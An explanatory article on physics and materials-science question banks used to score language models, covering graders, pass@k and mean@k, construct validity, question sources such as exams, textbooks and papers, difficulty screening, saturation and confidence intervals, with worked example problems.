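# Subject question banks for testing language models in physics and materials science: what they measure and where they mislead

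## From a set of questions to a claim about a subject

A subject question bank is a fixed set of questions from one field, each paired with an answer that the bank's makers consider correct. Researchers use these banks to score large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI researchers usually call a question bank a "benchmark", though that word also covers tests without fixed answers. Physics has many banks, including UGPhysics, which contains undergraduate exercises, CMT-Benchmark, which contains problems in condensed matter theory, and CritPt, which contains research-level problems from across the field. Banks in materials science include MaScQA and MatSciBench.

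People usually take a model's percentage score on a question bank as evidence of its ability in the subject. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) begin *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 32.3% on CritPt and 47.3% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a bank of expert-written questions in many subjects. The natural interpretation is that the best models still struggle with advanced physics, and they set out to test it. People tend to draw the opposite conclusion from high scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a result as though the score and the ability were the same thing.

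### How one question becomes part of a score

A bank needs a question, a reference answer, a grader and a scoring rule. The reference answer is the one the bank's makers consider correct, and the reference answers together form the answer key. The grader is a program or another language model that decides whether a response matches the reference answer. The scoring rule combines the grader's verdicts into one number. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) adds a fifth component, the code that builds the model's input from the stored question. Some banks also supply worked solutions, but in a closed-ended bank, where every question has a definite final answer, a response may reach that answer by any method.

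*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,340 questions from college textbooks and printed one of them in full. The problem is to find the minimum yield strength of a spring steel that has a Young's modulus of 207 GPa and must have a modulus of resilience of at least 2.07 MPa.

The modulus of resilience, U, is the energy per unit volume that the steel can absorb and still spring back to its original shape. Young's modulus, E, measures stiffness: it is the ratio of stress to strain while the steel stretches elastically. The yield strength, σ, is the stress at which permanent deformation begins. Up to that point stress rises in proportion to strain, so the stored energy is the area of a triangle with height σ and base σ/E:

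U = ½ × σ × (σ/E) = σ²/(2E)

Solving for the yield strength, and writing 207 GPa as 207,000 MPa so that the units agree, gives

σ = √(2UE) = √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000) ≈ 926 MPa.

The bank stores 926 as the reference answer and MPa as the unit, and labels the question "easy". A program adds a sentence to the question that names the unit. The model also receives a standing instruction to act as a renowned professor of materials engineering, reason step by step, and put the final number, without its unit, in a box.

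A program grades numerical questions like this one by fixed rules. It accepts answers within 5% of the reference value, 926, so anything from about 880 to 972 passes, including 930. Forgetting the factor of two gives 655, and forgetting to convert gigapascals gives 29, so both fail. An answer of 0.926 also fails, even though it is the correct strength in gigapascals, because the program compares it with 926. A lucky guess of 900 gets the same score as a full derivation.

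Each model's score is the percentage of its answers that were accepted. On the 1,025 questions without images, the best score Zhang and colleagues report is 75.22% (771 accepted answers), for DeepSeek-R1, followed by 75.02% (769) for GPT-5. If we treat the questions as a random sample from a larger set of similar questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of two questions gives no reason to prefer either model.

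### Several attempts at the same question

A language model draws its output from a probability distribution, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore often ask each question several times and report mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, or pass@k, the share of questions the model solved at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model tries four questions four times each. It gets the first right every time, the second three times, the third once and the fourth never. Eight of the sixteen attempts succeeded, so mean@4 is 50%. The model solved three of the four questions at least once, so pass@4 is 75%. A more consistent model that always solves the first two questions and never solves the others has the same mean@4, but its pass@4 is only 50%.

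Testers can also run more attempts than the k they report. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For the question that the first model solved once in four tries, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half. The bank's figure is the average of these values over all its questions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the estimator to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and points out that it assumes independent attempts.

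Mean@k estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, as *N-GRPO* (2026) explains, so it suits a reader who wants to know what to expect from asking once. Pass@k shows whether the model can produce a right answer in k attempts. That helps a user only if they can tell which attempt is right, and a physicist with a new calculation has no answer key. The two scores can differ considerably. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, before any correction of the bank, Ansari and colleagues measured a mean@4 of 47.3% and a pass@4 of 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some sources use other names for these measures. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, uses "pass@1" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* to mean the average over all repeats, which with five repeats is mean@5.

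### Who relies on the scores

Yanguas-Gil notes that AI researchers use benchmarks heavily when they train models or fine-tune them (train them further on narrower material). The scores help researchers decide which changes count as improvements, and so influence what they try next.

Comparison sites combine the scores into rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, and 40 hard questions from the second version of CritPt make up 10% of it. A model that solves four more of those questions on every attempt therefore gains one index point. When the company launched this version of the index in October 2026, one point separated the top two models. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed science among the strengths of GPT-6.2 Astra, partly because the model had come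 second on the same 40 questions.

A materials scientist who reads a score of 75% wants to know how well the model will handle problems in the laboratory, rather than whether this month's version beats last month's. Experiments take time and money, and a wrong instruction can damage an instrument. Yanguas-Gil warns that in semiconductor processing, contamination can pass through several production steps before anyone detects it.

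### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did, because they needed tests for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They wanted their tests to have what they called construct validity. For language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines this as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In MatSciBench, the phenomenon is reasoning in materials science, the task is solving textbook problems, the metric is the share of final answers that the grader accepts, and the claim is that the models tested have clear limits at college level. Of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 53.4% offered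 some evidence of construct validity.

Theorists disagree about where validity resides. On one view it belongs to the test: the ability has to cause the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two views as compatible but work with the other, which they take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Here validity belongs to the conclusion that someone draws. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, or in symbols

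M ∧ A → I.

The same scores can be good evidence that one model ranks above another but poor evidence that either understands metallurgy, because the second conclusion needs more assumptions. One way to test a conclusion is to state it, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that listing the assumptions is not enough for a theoretical construct, which also needs a nomological network, a theory that connects it with other constructs and with things one can observe. "Understanding physics" seems to be such a construct. The assumptions still need to be listed, but this argument suggests that the one about understanding will be the hardest to check.

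### Five premises between the score and the conclusion

According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), Kane found at least three inferences in any use of a standardized test. Users infer a score from the responses, then infer general performance on such tests from the score, and then infer performance in the wider field. When someone claims that a model is competent in physics or materials science because it scored well on a question bank, these inferences amount to five premises.

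1. Each question is well posed, so that its wording fixes exactly one correct answer up to equivalent forms, and the answer key gives that answer. When this premise fails, the score usually comes out too low, because a model that solves the problem properly will disagree with a faulty key. Now and then a model makes the same mistake as the key's author and gains a point.

2. The grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A grader that turns away correct answers, like the spring strength in gigapascals, makes the score too low. One that lets wrong answers through makes it too high.

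3. The model had not met the question or its answer before the test. If it had, the score is too high as a measure of what the model can work out, since a model can reproduce "926" without doing any calculation.

4. Reaching the answer takes the understanding in question. If a shortcut is enough, the count of right answers is accurate but overstates the understanding behind it. The spring question needs one remembered formula, a change of units and a square root, and a solver can manage all of that with no idea why the formula holds. The error can also run the other way, when a slip in long arithmetic sinks a response whose physics was sound.

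5. The questions represent the work named in the conclusion. Here too the conclusion can err in either direction. A textbook problem supplies every quantity the solver needs, whereas an engineer choosing a spring steel must also think about fatigue, corrosion and price, so a good score on such problems may promise too much. A bank of deliberately difficult problems may make a model look worse than it would be at routine ones.

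Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the inference can fail even when the others hold. A plausible score doesn't prove that every step holds, because errors can cancel. For example, a model might be able to solve 80 of 100 questions unaided. If ten of the reference answers are wrong, spread proportionally across the questions it can and cannot solve, it loses eight points and scores 72. If it has also memorized the answers to eight questions that it could not have solved, it scores 80 again. That score matches its unaided ability only by accident, and correcting the reference answers would raise it to 88.

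*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) observes that different groups commonly produce the evidence for the premises in separate studies, which someone later assembles into one argument, and that strong support for one link in the argument cannot make up for a weak link elsewhere. The studies have to concern the same bank and, for some premises, the same model. A careful check of the UGPhysics answer key does not show whether CritPt's key is right, and a problem that was absent from the training data of a 2024 model may be in the training data of a 2026 model.

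## Exams, textbooks, papers and unpublished work as sources of questions

The source of a bank's questions largely decides what the bank can test. Banks in physics and materials science draw on four main sources. Exams supply questions written to rank candidates, along with an official answer key. Textbooks supply exercises that give students practice in a method they have just learned. Research papers supply findings, which the makers of a bank turn into questions. Physicists also supply unpublished work by writing new problems specifically to test models.

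### Exams

*MaScQA* (Zaki, Jayadeva and colleagues, 2023) contains 650 questions on materials science and metallurgical engineering from the Graduate Aptitude Test in Engineering (GATE), a national exam that more than 800,000 people a year take for admission to master's and doctoral courses in India. The reference answers come from the official keys, which one of the organizing institutes posts on its website. The questions come in four types, and GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did much better on some types than on others when told to reason step by step.

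| Question type | Number | Score from guessing | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, mostly about concepts | 284 | 25% | 77.1% |
| Matching the items of two lists, with four options | 70 | 25% | 92.9% |
| Calculation with four options | 68 | 25% | 50.0% |
| Calculation without options | 228 | 0% | 39.0% |

Guessing alone would score about 16% on the whole bank. GPT-4 got about 75% of the questions with options right, against 39% of those without, but the options do not explain the whole gap, because most questions with options ask about concepts, while every question without them needs a calculation. Comparing only the calculation questions, with and without options, is fairer. The gap there is 11 points, which could be chance because the smaller group has only 68 questions.

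Zaki and colleagues drew up a list of 14 topics with the help of lecturers in the subject, and two experts assigned each question to one of them. Thermodynamics has 114 questions and atomic structure has 100, together a third of the bank. The other topics include magnetic properties, fluid mechanics, and processes such as welding and annealing. The examiners chose this balance, which favors a model that is good at thermodynamics over one that is good at testing finished parts for flaws.

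Exams also make it possible to compare a model with people, because students have already taken them. Zaki and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did better than the average student and came close to passing. To make the same comparison with textbook exercises, researchers would usually have to collect human scores themselves.

The average question is 50 words long and calls for a multiple-choice or numerical answer. No question requires writing out a derivation, explaining why a weld cracked, or planning a test to find the cause.

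### Textbooks

For MatSciBench, Zhang and colleagues identified the main subfields of materials science, then looked in each for textbooks that included solutions and were available online. Materials scientists guided the choice of ten books. Software from the AI company Mistral converted the scanned pages into text and images, and a parsing program extracted the example problems with their solutions. Conversion can introduce errors, such as reading 10⁻³ as 103, so people reviewed and corrected every entry with help from a language model.

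Zhang and colleagues kept only questions whose answer is a number or a formula. Of the 1,340 questions left, 1,236 have numerical answers and 104 have formulas. This filter excludes the many textbook exercises that begin with "explain", "sketch" or "compare". Only 27 questions come from *Materials and Process Selection for Engineering Design*, while 83 come from *Mechanical Behavior of Materials*. The difference may partly reflect how many worked examples each book contains, but the filter may also contribute, because choosing a material for a part seldom produces a single number.

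In the textbook, a worked example appears in the chapter that teaches its method, so students can tell which formula to use. The bank is somewhat harder because that hint is missing, and a model has to recognize that a spring problem calls for the modulus of resilience.

The PHYSICS dataset, released in 2025, applies the same approach to physics on a larger scale. It contains 16,568 problems from more than 100 textbooks, ranging from high school to graduate courses, and is divided into parts for training and testing models. *Physics*, by Feng, Zhao and colleagues, describes a different bank with almost the same name. That bank has 1,297 expert-annotated, university-level problems in six areas, from classical mechanics to optics. The best model tested on it, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 59.9%. A score reported "on PHYSICS" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which bank was used.

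UGPhysics contains 5,520 undergraduate problems in English and Chinese. Ansari and colleagues group it with the banks whose makers took or adapted questions from existing exercises and exams. Such questions are easy to collect and come with answers, but they are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

#### Figures, and an engineering example

Materials scientists and engineers spend much of their time reading figures. MatSciBench has 315 questions with images. GPT-5 had the best score on these, 53.0%, compared with its 75.0% on the questions without images. Zhang and colleagues traced more than half of the substantive errors on image questions to misread data. The worst cases were plots from which the model had to read a precise number.

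An engineering bank almost has to include images, because circuit problems usually come with a diagram. EEE-Bench, from 2024, combines text with diagrams in 2,860 problems from ten areas of electrical and electronics engineering, including analog circuits and control systems. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 46.8%.

In both banks the model reads an existing figure, whereas engineers are mostly paid to design things. Design questions are harder to mark. The gain of a given amplifier has one right answer, but many designs could provide that gain, and a tester would have to simulate or build each one to mark it.

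### Research papers

Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) objected in *MSQA* that short answers like those in MaScQA reveal little about a model's ability to reason at length and explain. They wanted graduate-level questions with full explanations as answers. Specialists would have needed a long time to write these by hand, so the team used language models to generate them from published papers.

One question bank was built from a collection of 2.4 million materials science papers published between 2000 and 2021. To get a varied sample, 50,000 papers were chosen at random and sorted into ten clusters by the similarity of their abstracts, and 300 were picked from each cluster. GPT-4o summarized the main findings of each abstract, noted whether the paper introduced a method or reported a result, and drafted questions to match. It then selected the questions that the paper's methods or results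 section could answer. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) wrote answers, and GPT-4o merged these into one reference answer, taking account of where they agreed. A filter removed questions that made no sense without the paper, and materials scientists removed others that were unclear, wrong or irrelevant.

This left 1,757 questions with reference answers that average 150 words. Two doctoral students checked 50 of the pairs and judged 92.86% of the answers to be correct, relevant and coherent, although no whole number of answers out of 50 gives that percentage. If the sample is typical, more than 100 reference answers in the bank are incorrect, irrelevant or incoherent.

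Cheung and colleagues also made a true-or-false version, because having a model mark long answers is expensive. In their first attempts, the question often revealed the answer, and too many of the answers were "true". They then chose each label in advance and had GPT-4o write a question to fit it, which produced 878 true and 879 false items. Random guessing scores 50% on these on average.

One published example concerns tetraphenylethylene carboxylate, a fluorescent compound whose molecules clump together in water. The question is what happens to the clumps as the liquid-filled space around them shrinks from micrometers to less than a micrometer. According to the reference answer, they change in two steps. The first ends at 2 micrometers, and the second, in which the clumps become denser, begins below 0.5 micrometers.

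A solver cannot work out those two thresholds from the question the way one can work out the yield strength of a spring steel, because they are what one group of researchers found in one experiment. A good chemist who has not read the paper might predict that confinement packs the molecules more tightly, but would need luck to predict two steps. The question therefore tests mainly whether the model knows the finding. In support of this reading, the scores of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5-7B rose notably when Cheung and colleagues gave models relevant paragraphs from the papers.

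Papers cover topics that the other sources mostly lack. Nearly half of the questions (818) concern the relationship between a material's structure and its properties, 257 concern synthesis and processing, and 93 concern failure and degradation. To answer them, a model has to explain a mechanism in words. But abstracts rarely mention failed syntheses or explanations that the researchers considered and rejected, so questions generated from abstracts are unlikely to cover them.

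Cheung and colleagues reported accuracies of up to 84.5% for proprietary models and about 60.5% for the best open model. The open models were small, such as Llama-3-8B, so the gap may be due more to size than to openness. GPT-4o drafted the questions, merged the reference answers and marked the long responses, counting "mostly correct" as correct. This may have favored models that explain things the way GPT-4o does.

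### Unpublished problems

Unpublished problems are useful for testing because a model cannot have memorized the answers. They take a lot of work to produce, since someone has to invent and solve each one.

#### PHYBench

PHYBench (2025) contains 500 original problems written by physics students, ranging from high school to Physics Olympiad level. The problems are similar in style to textbook exercises, and Ansari and colleagues group PHYBench with the banks drawn from public sources because its problems are about as difficult as the ones in those banks.

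In one problem, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, and a rope holds them together at the height of their centers. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the solver has to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centers form a regular tetrahedron. Each lower ball pushes on the top ball with a force N along the line between their centers, and the cosine of that line's angle to the vertical is √(2/3). The three vertical components carry the weight, so 3N√(2/3) = P, which gives N = P/√6. The horizontal component of N is N/√3 = P/(3√2), and this pushes each lower ball outward. The rope leaves each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, so it pulls the ball inward with a force of √3 × T. Setting the two equal gives

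T = P/(3√6) ≈ 0.136 P.

No step is difficult, but the solver has to recognize the tetrahedron, choose the right forces, and assume that the balls are frictionless and that the rope was not already tight. Exercises like this test such modeling well. The answer is a short expression in the symbols used in the question.

#### TPBench

For *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 57 problems at five levels, from easy undergraduate exercises to research. They required each problem to be well posed and original, with an answer that a program can check and that a solver with faulty reasoning cannot guess or recall. Almost half of the problems are new. Most of the others come from the team's own course material, and a few come from very recent papers. The team reworded problems so that a web search would not find the answers. They published ten problems and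 keep the rest private.

Each of the eleven problems at the top level is one nontrivial step of the kind found in a research paper. Chung and colleagues think a good graduate student in theoretical physics could do most of them. They point out that a researcher must also establish why a question matters and arrange a series of such steps to answer it, skills they did not try to test.

A question bank written by experts covers the fields they know. In TPBench, 37 of the 57 problems are in cosmology and high-energy theory, and the first version has none from condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids.

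#### CritPt

More than 50 physicists from 30 institutions wrote the 71 research problems in CritPt, according to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. The paper compares a problem's difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise a professor might give a new graduate student. Condensed matter is the largest area, with 25 problems, while fluid dynamics and biophysics have two each.

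Most of the problems change the conditions of a published result (as a follow-up project would), apply a known method to a system where doing so takes thought, or ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out. Some combine these. The writers also used failed attempts and tedious calculations from their own research, which a bank like MSQA cannot draw on.

The writers also broke the challenges down into 190 smaller questions, called checkpoints. One published challenge concerns a code that stores two qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) in four physical ones to detect errors. In its first checkpoint, two gates prepare an entangled state, each acting on its own pair of qubits. Each gate fails with probability p, and a failure applies one of 15 equally likely errors to that gate's pair. The solver must find the fidelity, a measure of how close the final state is to the intended one.

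Three of the 15 errors happen to leave such an entangled pair unchanged, so a pair is damaged only with probability 12p/15. Both pairs have to survive, which gives

F = (1 − 12p/15)².

With a failure rate of 1%, the fidelity is about 98.4%. The full challenge has a longer circuit with five two-qubit gates and an extra qubit that flags errors. The task is to find the fidelity of the runs that remain after discarding every run with a detectable error. The answer is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p, with coefficients such as 253,952/50,625, so it can't be reached by guessing.

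Zhu and colleagues released the solution to this challenge and withheld the other 70, so testers have to send a model's answers to the makers' grading server. Withholding the solutions keeps them out of training data, but it also prevents outside physicists from checking them for mistakes. Ansari and colleagues had to derive the solutions themselves when they examined the bank.

### What the demand for a checkable answer removes

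Chung and colleagues explain in unusual detail what they left out of TPBench and why. Their method of checking is to have the model write its answer as a short program. One undergraduate problem asks for the angular frequency of a photon after it scatters off an electron. The answer is

ω = 1 / [ħ/E + (ħ/mc²)(1 − cos θ)],

where E is the photon's original energy, m the electron's mass, θ the scattering angle, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The model writes a function that takes these five quantities and returns ω. The grader feeds the same numbers to this function and to the experts' own, and compares the results. It makes no difference how the model arranged the formula.

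This check works for ordinary algebra but fails for many of the things theoretical physicists calculate, because a program cannot easily recognize that different forms of the same physical answer are equal. The geometry of space around a black hole, for example, has infinitely many correct descriptions, one for each choice of coordinates. Integrals, tensors (arrays of quantities that change together when the coordinates change) and equations that contain derivatives of fields cause similar trouble. Chung and colleagues therefore left out every problem whose final answer contains any of these, though a solver may still need them along the way. Problems that ask for an equation of motion, the end result of much work in field theory, cannot be included until someone writes a better checker.

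Zhu and colleagues note that elegant results in physics often take values such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess. They therefore chose questions whose answers depend on the details of the system, such as long decimals, large integers or complicated expressions. This makes a right answer better evidence of a correct calculation, but the bank mostly leaves out the simple, general results that physicists tend to value most.

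Grading against a fixed answer also penalizes useful estimates. For small p, the error that remains in the quantum code is about 0.64p², so gates that fail 1% of the time leave an error of less than 0.01%. That estimate could be enough for a physicist deciding whether to use the code, but it would fail in CritPt because it does not match the full expression. MatSciBench's 5% tolerance allows for rounding but is too narrow for a rough estimate.

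Most question banks leave out derivations because they are hard to mark. Chung and colleagues had GPT-4o give whole solutions letter grades, as a teaching assistant would. The grades differed considerably between grading models and from those given by people, so the main results count only final answers. MSQA keeps explanations but relies on a language model to judge them.

Questions about experimental work mainly test calculation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a question cannot require a language model to run equipment, though it can require the model to design or interpret an experiment under realistic constraints. Even then, the answer has to be a number, an expression or a short program. A question might ask for the best setting of an instrument that somebody has already chosen. The format cannot test whether a model can decide which measurement would settle a dispute, or notice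 that a surprising signal comes from a loose cable.

### How the scores have aged

The first scores published for a question bank soon go out of date. GPT-4's score of 62.6% on MaScQA is from 2023. The MatSciBench results appeared in August 2026, but the newest model they cover is GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Three of the other banks have newer results.

| Bank | Best score at first publication | Best score in 2026, original bank | Best score in 2026, after experts corrected the bank |
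|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 49.8% (o1-mini) | 86.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 92.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| PHYBench | 36.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| CritPt | 4.0% (GPT-5, no tools) | 35.7% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 87.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The corrected scores, and the 2026 scores on the original UGPhysics and PHYBench, come from Ansari and colleagues. They tested samples of 100 questions from each of these two banks. After correction, 82 UGPhysics questions, 87 PHYBench questions and 54 CritPt challenges remained. The best score on the original PHYBench seemed to have risen by only ten points in about a year, but the corrected score was above 90%. The difference was mainly due to the original grader rejecting right answers.

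The CritPt paper reports two scores for GPT-5 without tools, 5.7% in the abstract and 4.0% in the results. With code execution and web search, GPT-5 scored 11.7% in the results. Zhu and colleagues suggested that a bank like theirs could remain difficult for new generations of models for a substantial time. About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original problems, with 35.7%. The second version has 70 challenges and lets models run code in a sandbox without internet access.

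TPBench has a longer record of rapid change. When Chung and colleagues began, the best model was GPT-4o, from May 2024, which could solve almost nothing beyond the undergraduate level. By February 2025, o3-mini solved 57% of the problems at the fourth level. The best result on the research problems was o1's 18%, or ten successes in 55 attempts. Tabarrok reported in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026) that in October 2026 an agent built on GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval, a newer set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. The problems were different and the agent could search the literature and run code, so the 18% and 98% scores do not measure progress on a fixed test. Still, the newer problems were hardly easier, since a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day.

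## What makes a question hard, and what selecting for hardness does

A problem that would take an expert a day is clearly hard, but the makers of question banks rarely time experts. They usually call a question hard because it comes from an advanced course, an expert rated it hard, its solution is long, or current models get it wrong. A question can be hard by one of these standards and easy by another, so a low score on a "hard" bank can mean different things.

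### Four meanings of "difficult"

The level of study shows what a person must have learned before attempting a question. Someone who hasn't learned about entropy can't begin most thermodynamics problems. But the level shows little about how much thought a problem takes. The spring-steel question comes from a college textbook and needs one formula, while PHYBench's problem about four stacked balls needs only school mechanics and is harder to work out. Prior learning is also a smaller obstacle for a model trained on many textbooks. All the questions in MaScQA come from exams at one level, yet GPT-4 did far better on the multiple-choice questions than on the calculations without options.

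Experts who rate problems one by one can allow for more, such as how many principles a problem combines, but they judge difficulty for people. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* compared difficulty for people and for models on 200 test items, each built from a correct and an incorrect version of a research abstract. The average rank correlation between a model and the human experts was 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. Physics problems are a very different task, so the figure may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that experts' ratings hold for models. People's actual results are firmer evidence of difficulty for people than ratings are. *HiPhO* (2025) uses recent physics Olympiads, the international competitions for school students, and compares models with the contestants' scores and the medal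 cutoffs, which show how hard the exams were for very good students.

Zhang and colleagues sorted MatSciBench's questions by difficulty, using the length of models' responses. They had six models answer the questions, labelled each question separately for each model based on response length, and took the majority label. This produced 766 easy, 365 medium and 209 hard questions. The same questions tended to draw longer responses across models, with a rank correlation above 0.5 for every pair.

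Longer solutions should be harder to get right, because each step can introduce an error. A solver who gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a five-step solution correctly 90% of the time, but a thirty-step solution only 55% of the time. Accuracy on MatSciBench did fall as the labels got harder. Some of that fall may come from how the labels were made, since all six labeling models were also among the eleven tested, and a model may write longer solutions to problems it is likely to get wrong. But accuracy also fell for models that had no part in the labeling, such as GPT-5, so the labels seem to capture difficulty that isn't specific to the labeling models. They will still underrate problems whose short solutions are hard to find, and overrate problems that take pages of routine arithmetic.

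The most direct way to look for models' limits is to define a hard question as one that current models fail, which requires no theory of what makes physics hard. But a model may fail because the physics is subtle, the fact is obscure, the plot is illegible or the reference answer is wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The standard also goes out of date as new models appear.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

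Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that current models failed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes the procedure. Contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. They also had to test questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

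The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve these questions, and about 6,000 remained as candidates. The organizers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 of them for the public bank. About 9% of these are in physics and 4% in engineering. The prizes were $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

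This kind of screening concentrates mistakes. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have a wrong reference answer. The screening model solves 80% of the 900 sound questions, so it fails 180 of them. It also "fails" all 100 faulty ones, assuming that it never happens to agree with a wrong key. The screen therefore keeps 280 questions, and 100 of those, or 36%, are faulty. In general, if a share e of the submissions is faulty and the model solves a share s of the sound ones, the faulty share of what remains is

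e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − s)].

A better screening model raises the share of faulty questions among the survivors. The share is 12% if the model solves 20% of the sound questions, and 69% if it solves 95%. Requiring several models to fail has a similar effect, because fewer sound questions stump all of them.

For Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than one attempt in five passed the screen. If 3% of the attempts had a faulty key and all of these passed, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. Reviewers could have caught many of the faulty keys, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full because the questions were so specialized. After two rounds of audits, the organizers still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public bank.

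Screening also makes the first scores hard to interpret. If o1 solves a certain question half the time but fails when the contributor tests it, the question gets in, and o1 then has an even chance of solving it in the final evaluation. This is one reason the screening models scored above zero, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1. DeepSeek-R1, which took no part in the screening, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. This doesn't show that it is better than o1, because the screening had removed questions that o1 could solve and kept those that only DeepSeek-R1 could.

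Screening for hardness lets through questions about obscure facts as easily as deep problems. One published question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. An anatomist who knows the bone can answer immediately, but nobody else can work it out.

Still, there is a good case for screening. In about four of every five attempts, the models did too well for the question to be accepted. Without the screen, experts would have spent much of their effort on questions that could not show improvement. Leading models were already above 90% on MMLU, a popular bank covering many subjects. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, remained informative for later models. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on the questions without images.

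It seems better to keep the screen and check the questions that survive it. In the example above, reviewers would have 280 questions to check instead of 1,000. If they found and removed 90 of the 100 faulty ones, the faulty share would fall from 36% to 5%.

### Saturation

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) intended *Humanity's Last Exam* to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version published in *Nature* a year later dropped the word "final" and announced a regularly updated successor, for use once models reach the highest score that the bank's errors allow. The bank would then be saturated, meaning that strong models would all score too high for it to distinguish between them.

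MaScQA is already saturated for good current models. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family further, largely on materials science papers, and compared it with the original on four banks. The fourth, their own, contains questions about the results of research studies.

| Bank | Original Qwen model | After further training | Difference in points |
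|---|---|---|---|
| MaScQA | 94.8% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| MSQA | 65.2% | 73.8% | 8.6 |
| MatSciBench | 58.4% | 72.4% | 14.0 |
| FrontierMat | 36.7% | 55.4% | 18.7 |

On MaScQA's 650 questions, the difference amounts to about one question. That result alone would suggest that the extra training had achieved nothing. Chen and colleagues designed the training around weaknesses they had found with FrontierMat, so the 18.7 points may exaggerate the general improvement. But the gains are also large on MatSciBench and MSQA, which other teams made. The original model missed only about 34 MaScQA questions, so its score could not have risen by more than 5.2 points, and the limit is lower still if any of those questions have faulty answer keys.

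Whether a bank is saturated depends on the models being tested. GPT-4 scored well below the maximum on MaScQA in 2023, and the bank could probably still rank small models that run on a phone. A score of 94.8% remains good evidence that a model can answer most questions from that exam.

### What a small bank can show

Banks of research-level problems tend to be small. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval by answering 49 of 50 problems correctly. If we treat those 50 problems as a random sample of similar ones, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

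The usual shortcut is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. Near 100% it breaks down, and here it gives a range of 94% to 102%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed score and n is the number of questions. The standard error on the right comes from the candidate rate p instead of the observed score. For 49 correct out of 50, the interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%. For 46 out of 50 it runs from about 81% to 97%. These intervals overlap a good deal, although one score is 98% and the other 92%. They also cover only the luck of which questions were asked. A faulty key or a bad grader can move the score by any amount.

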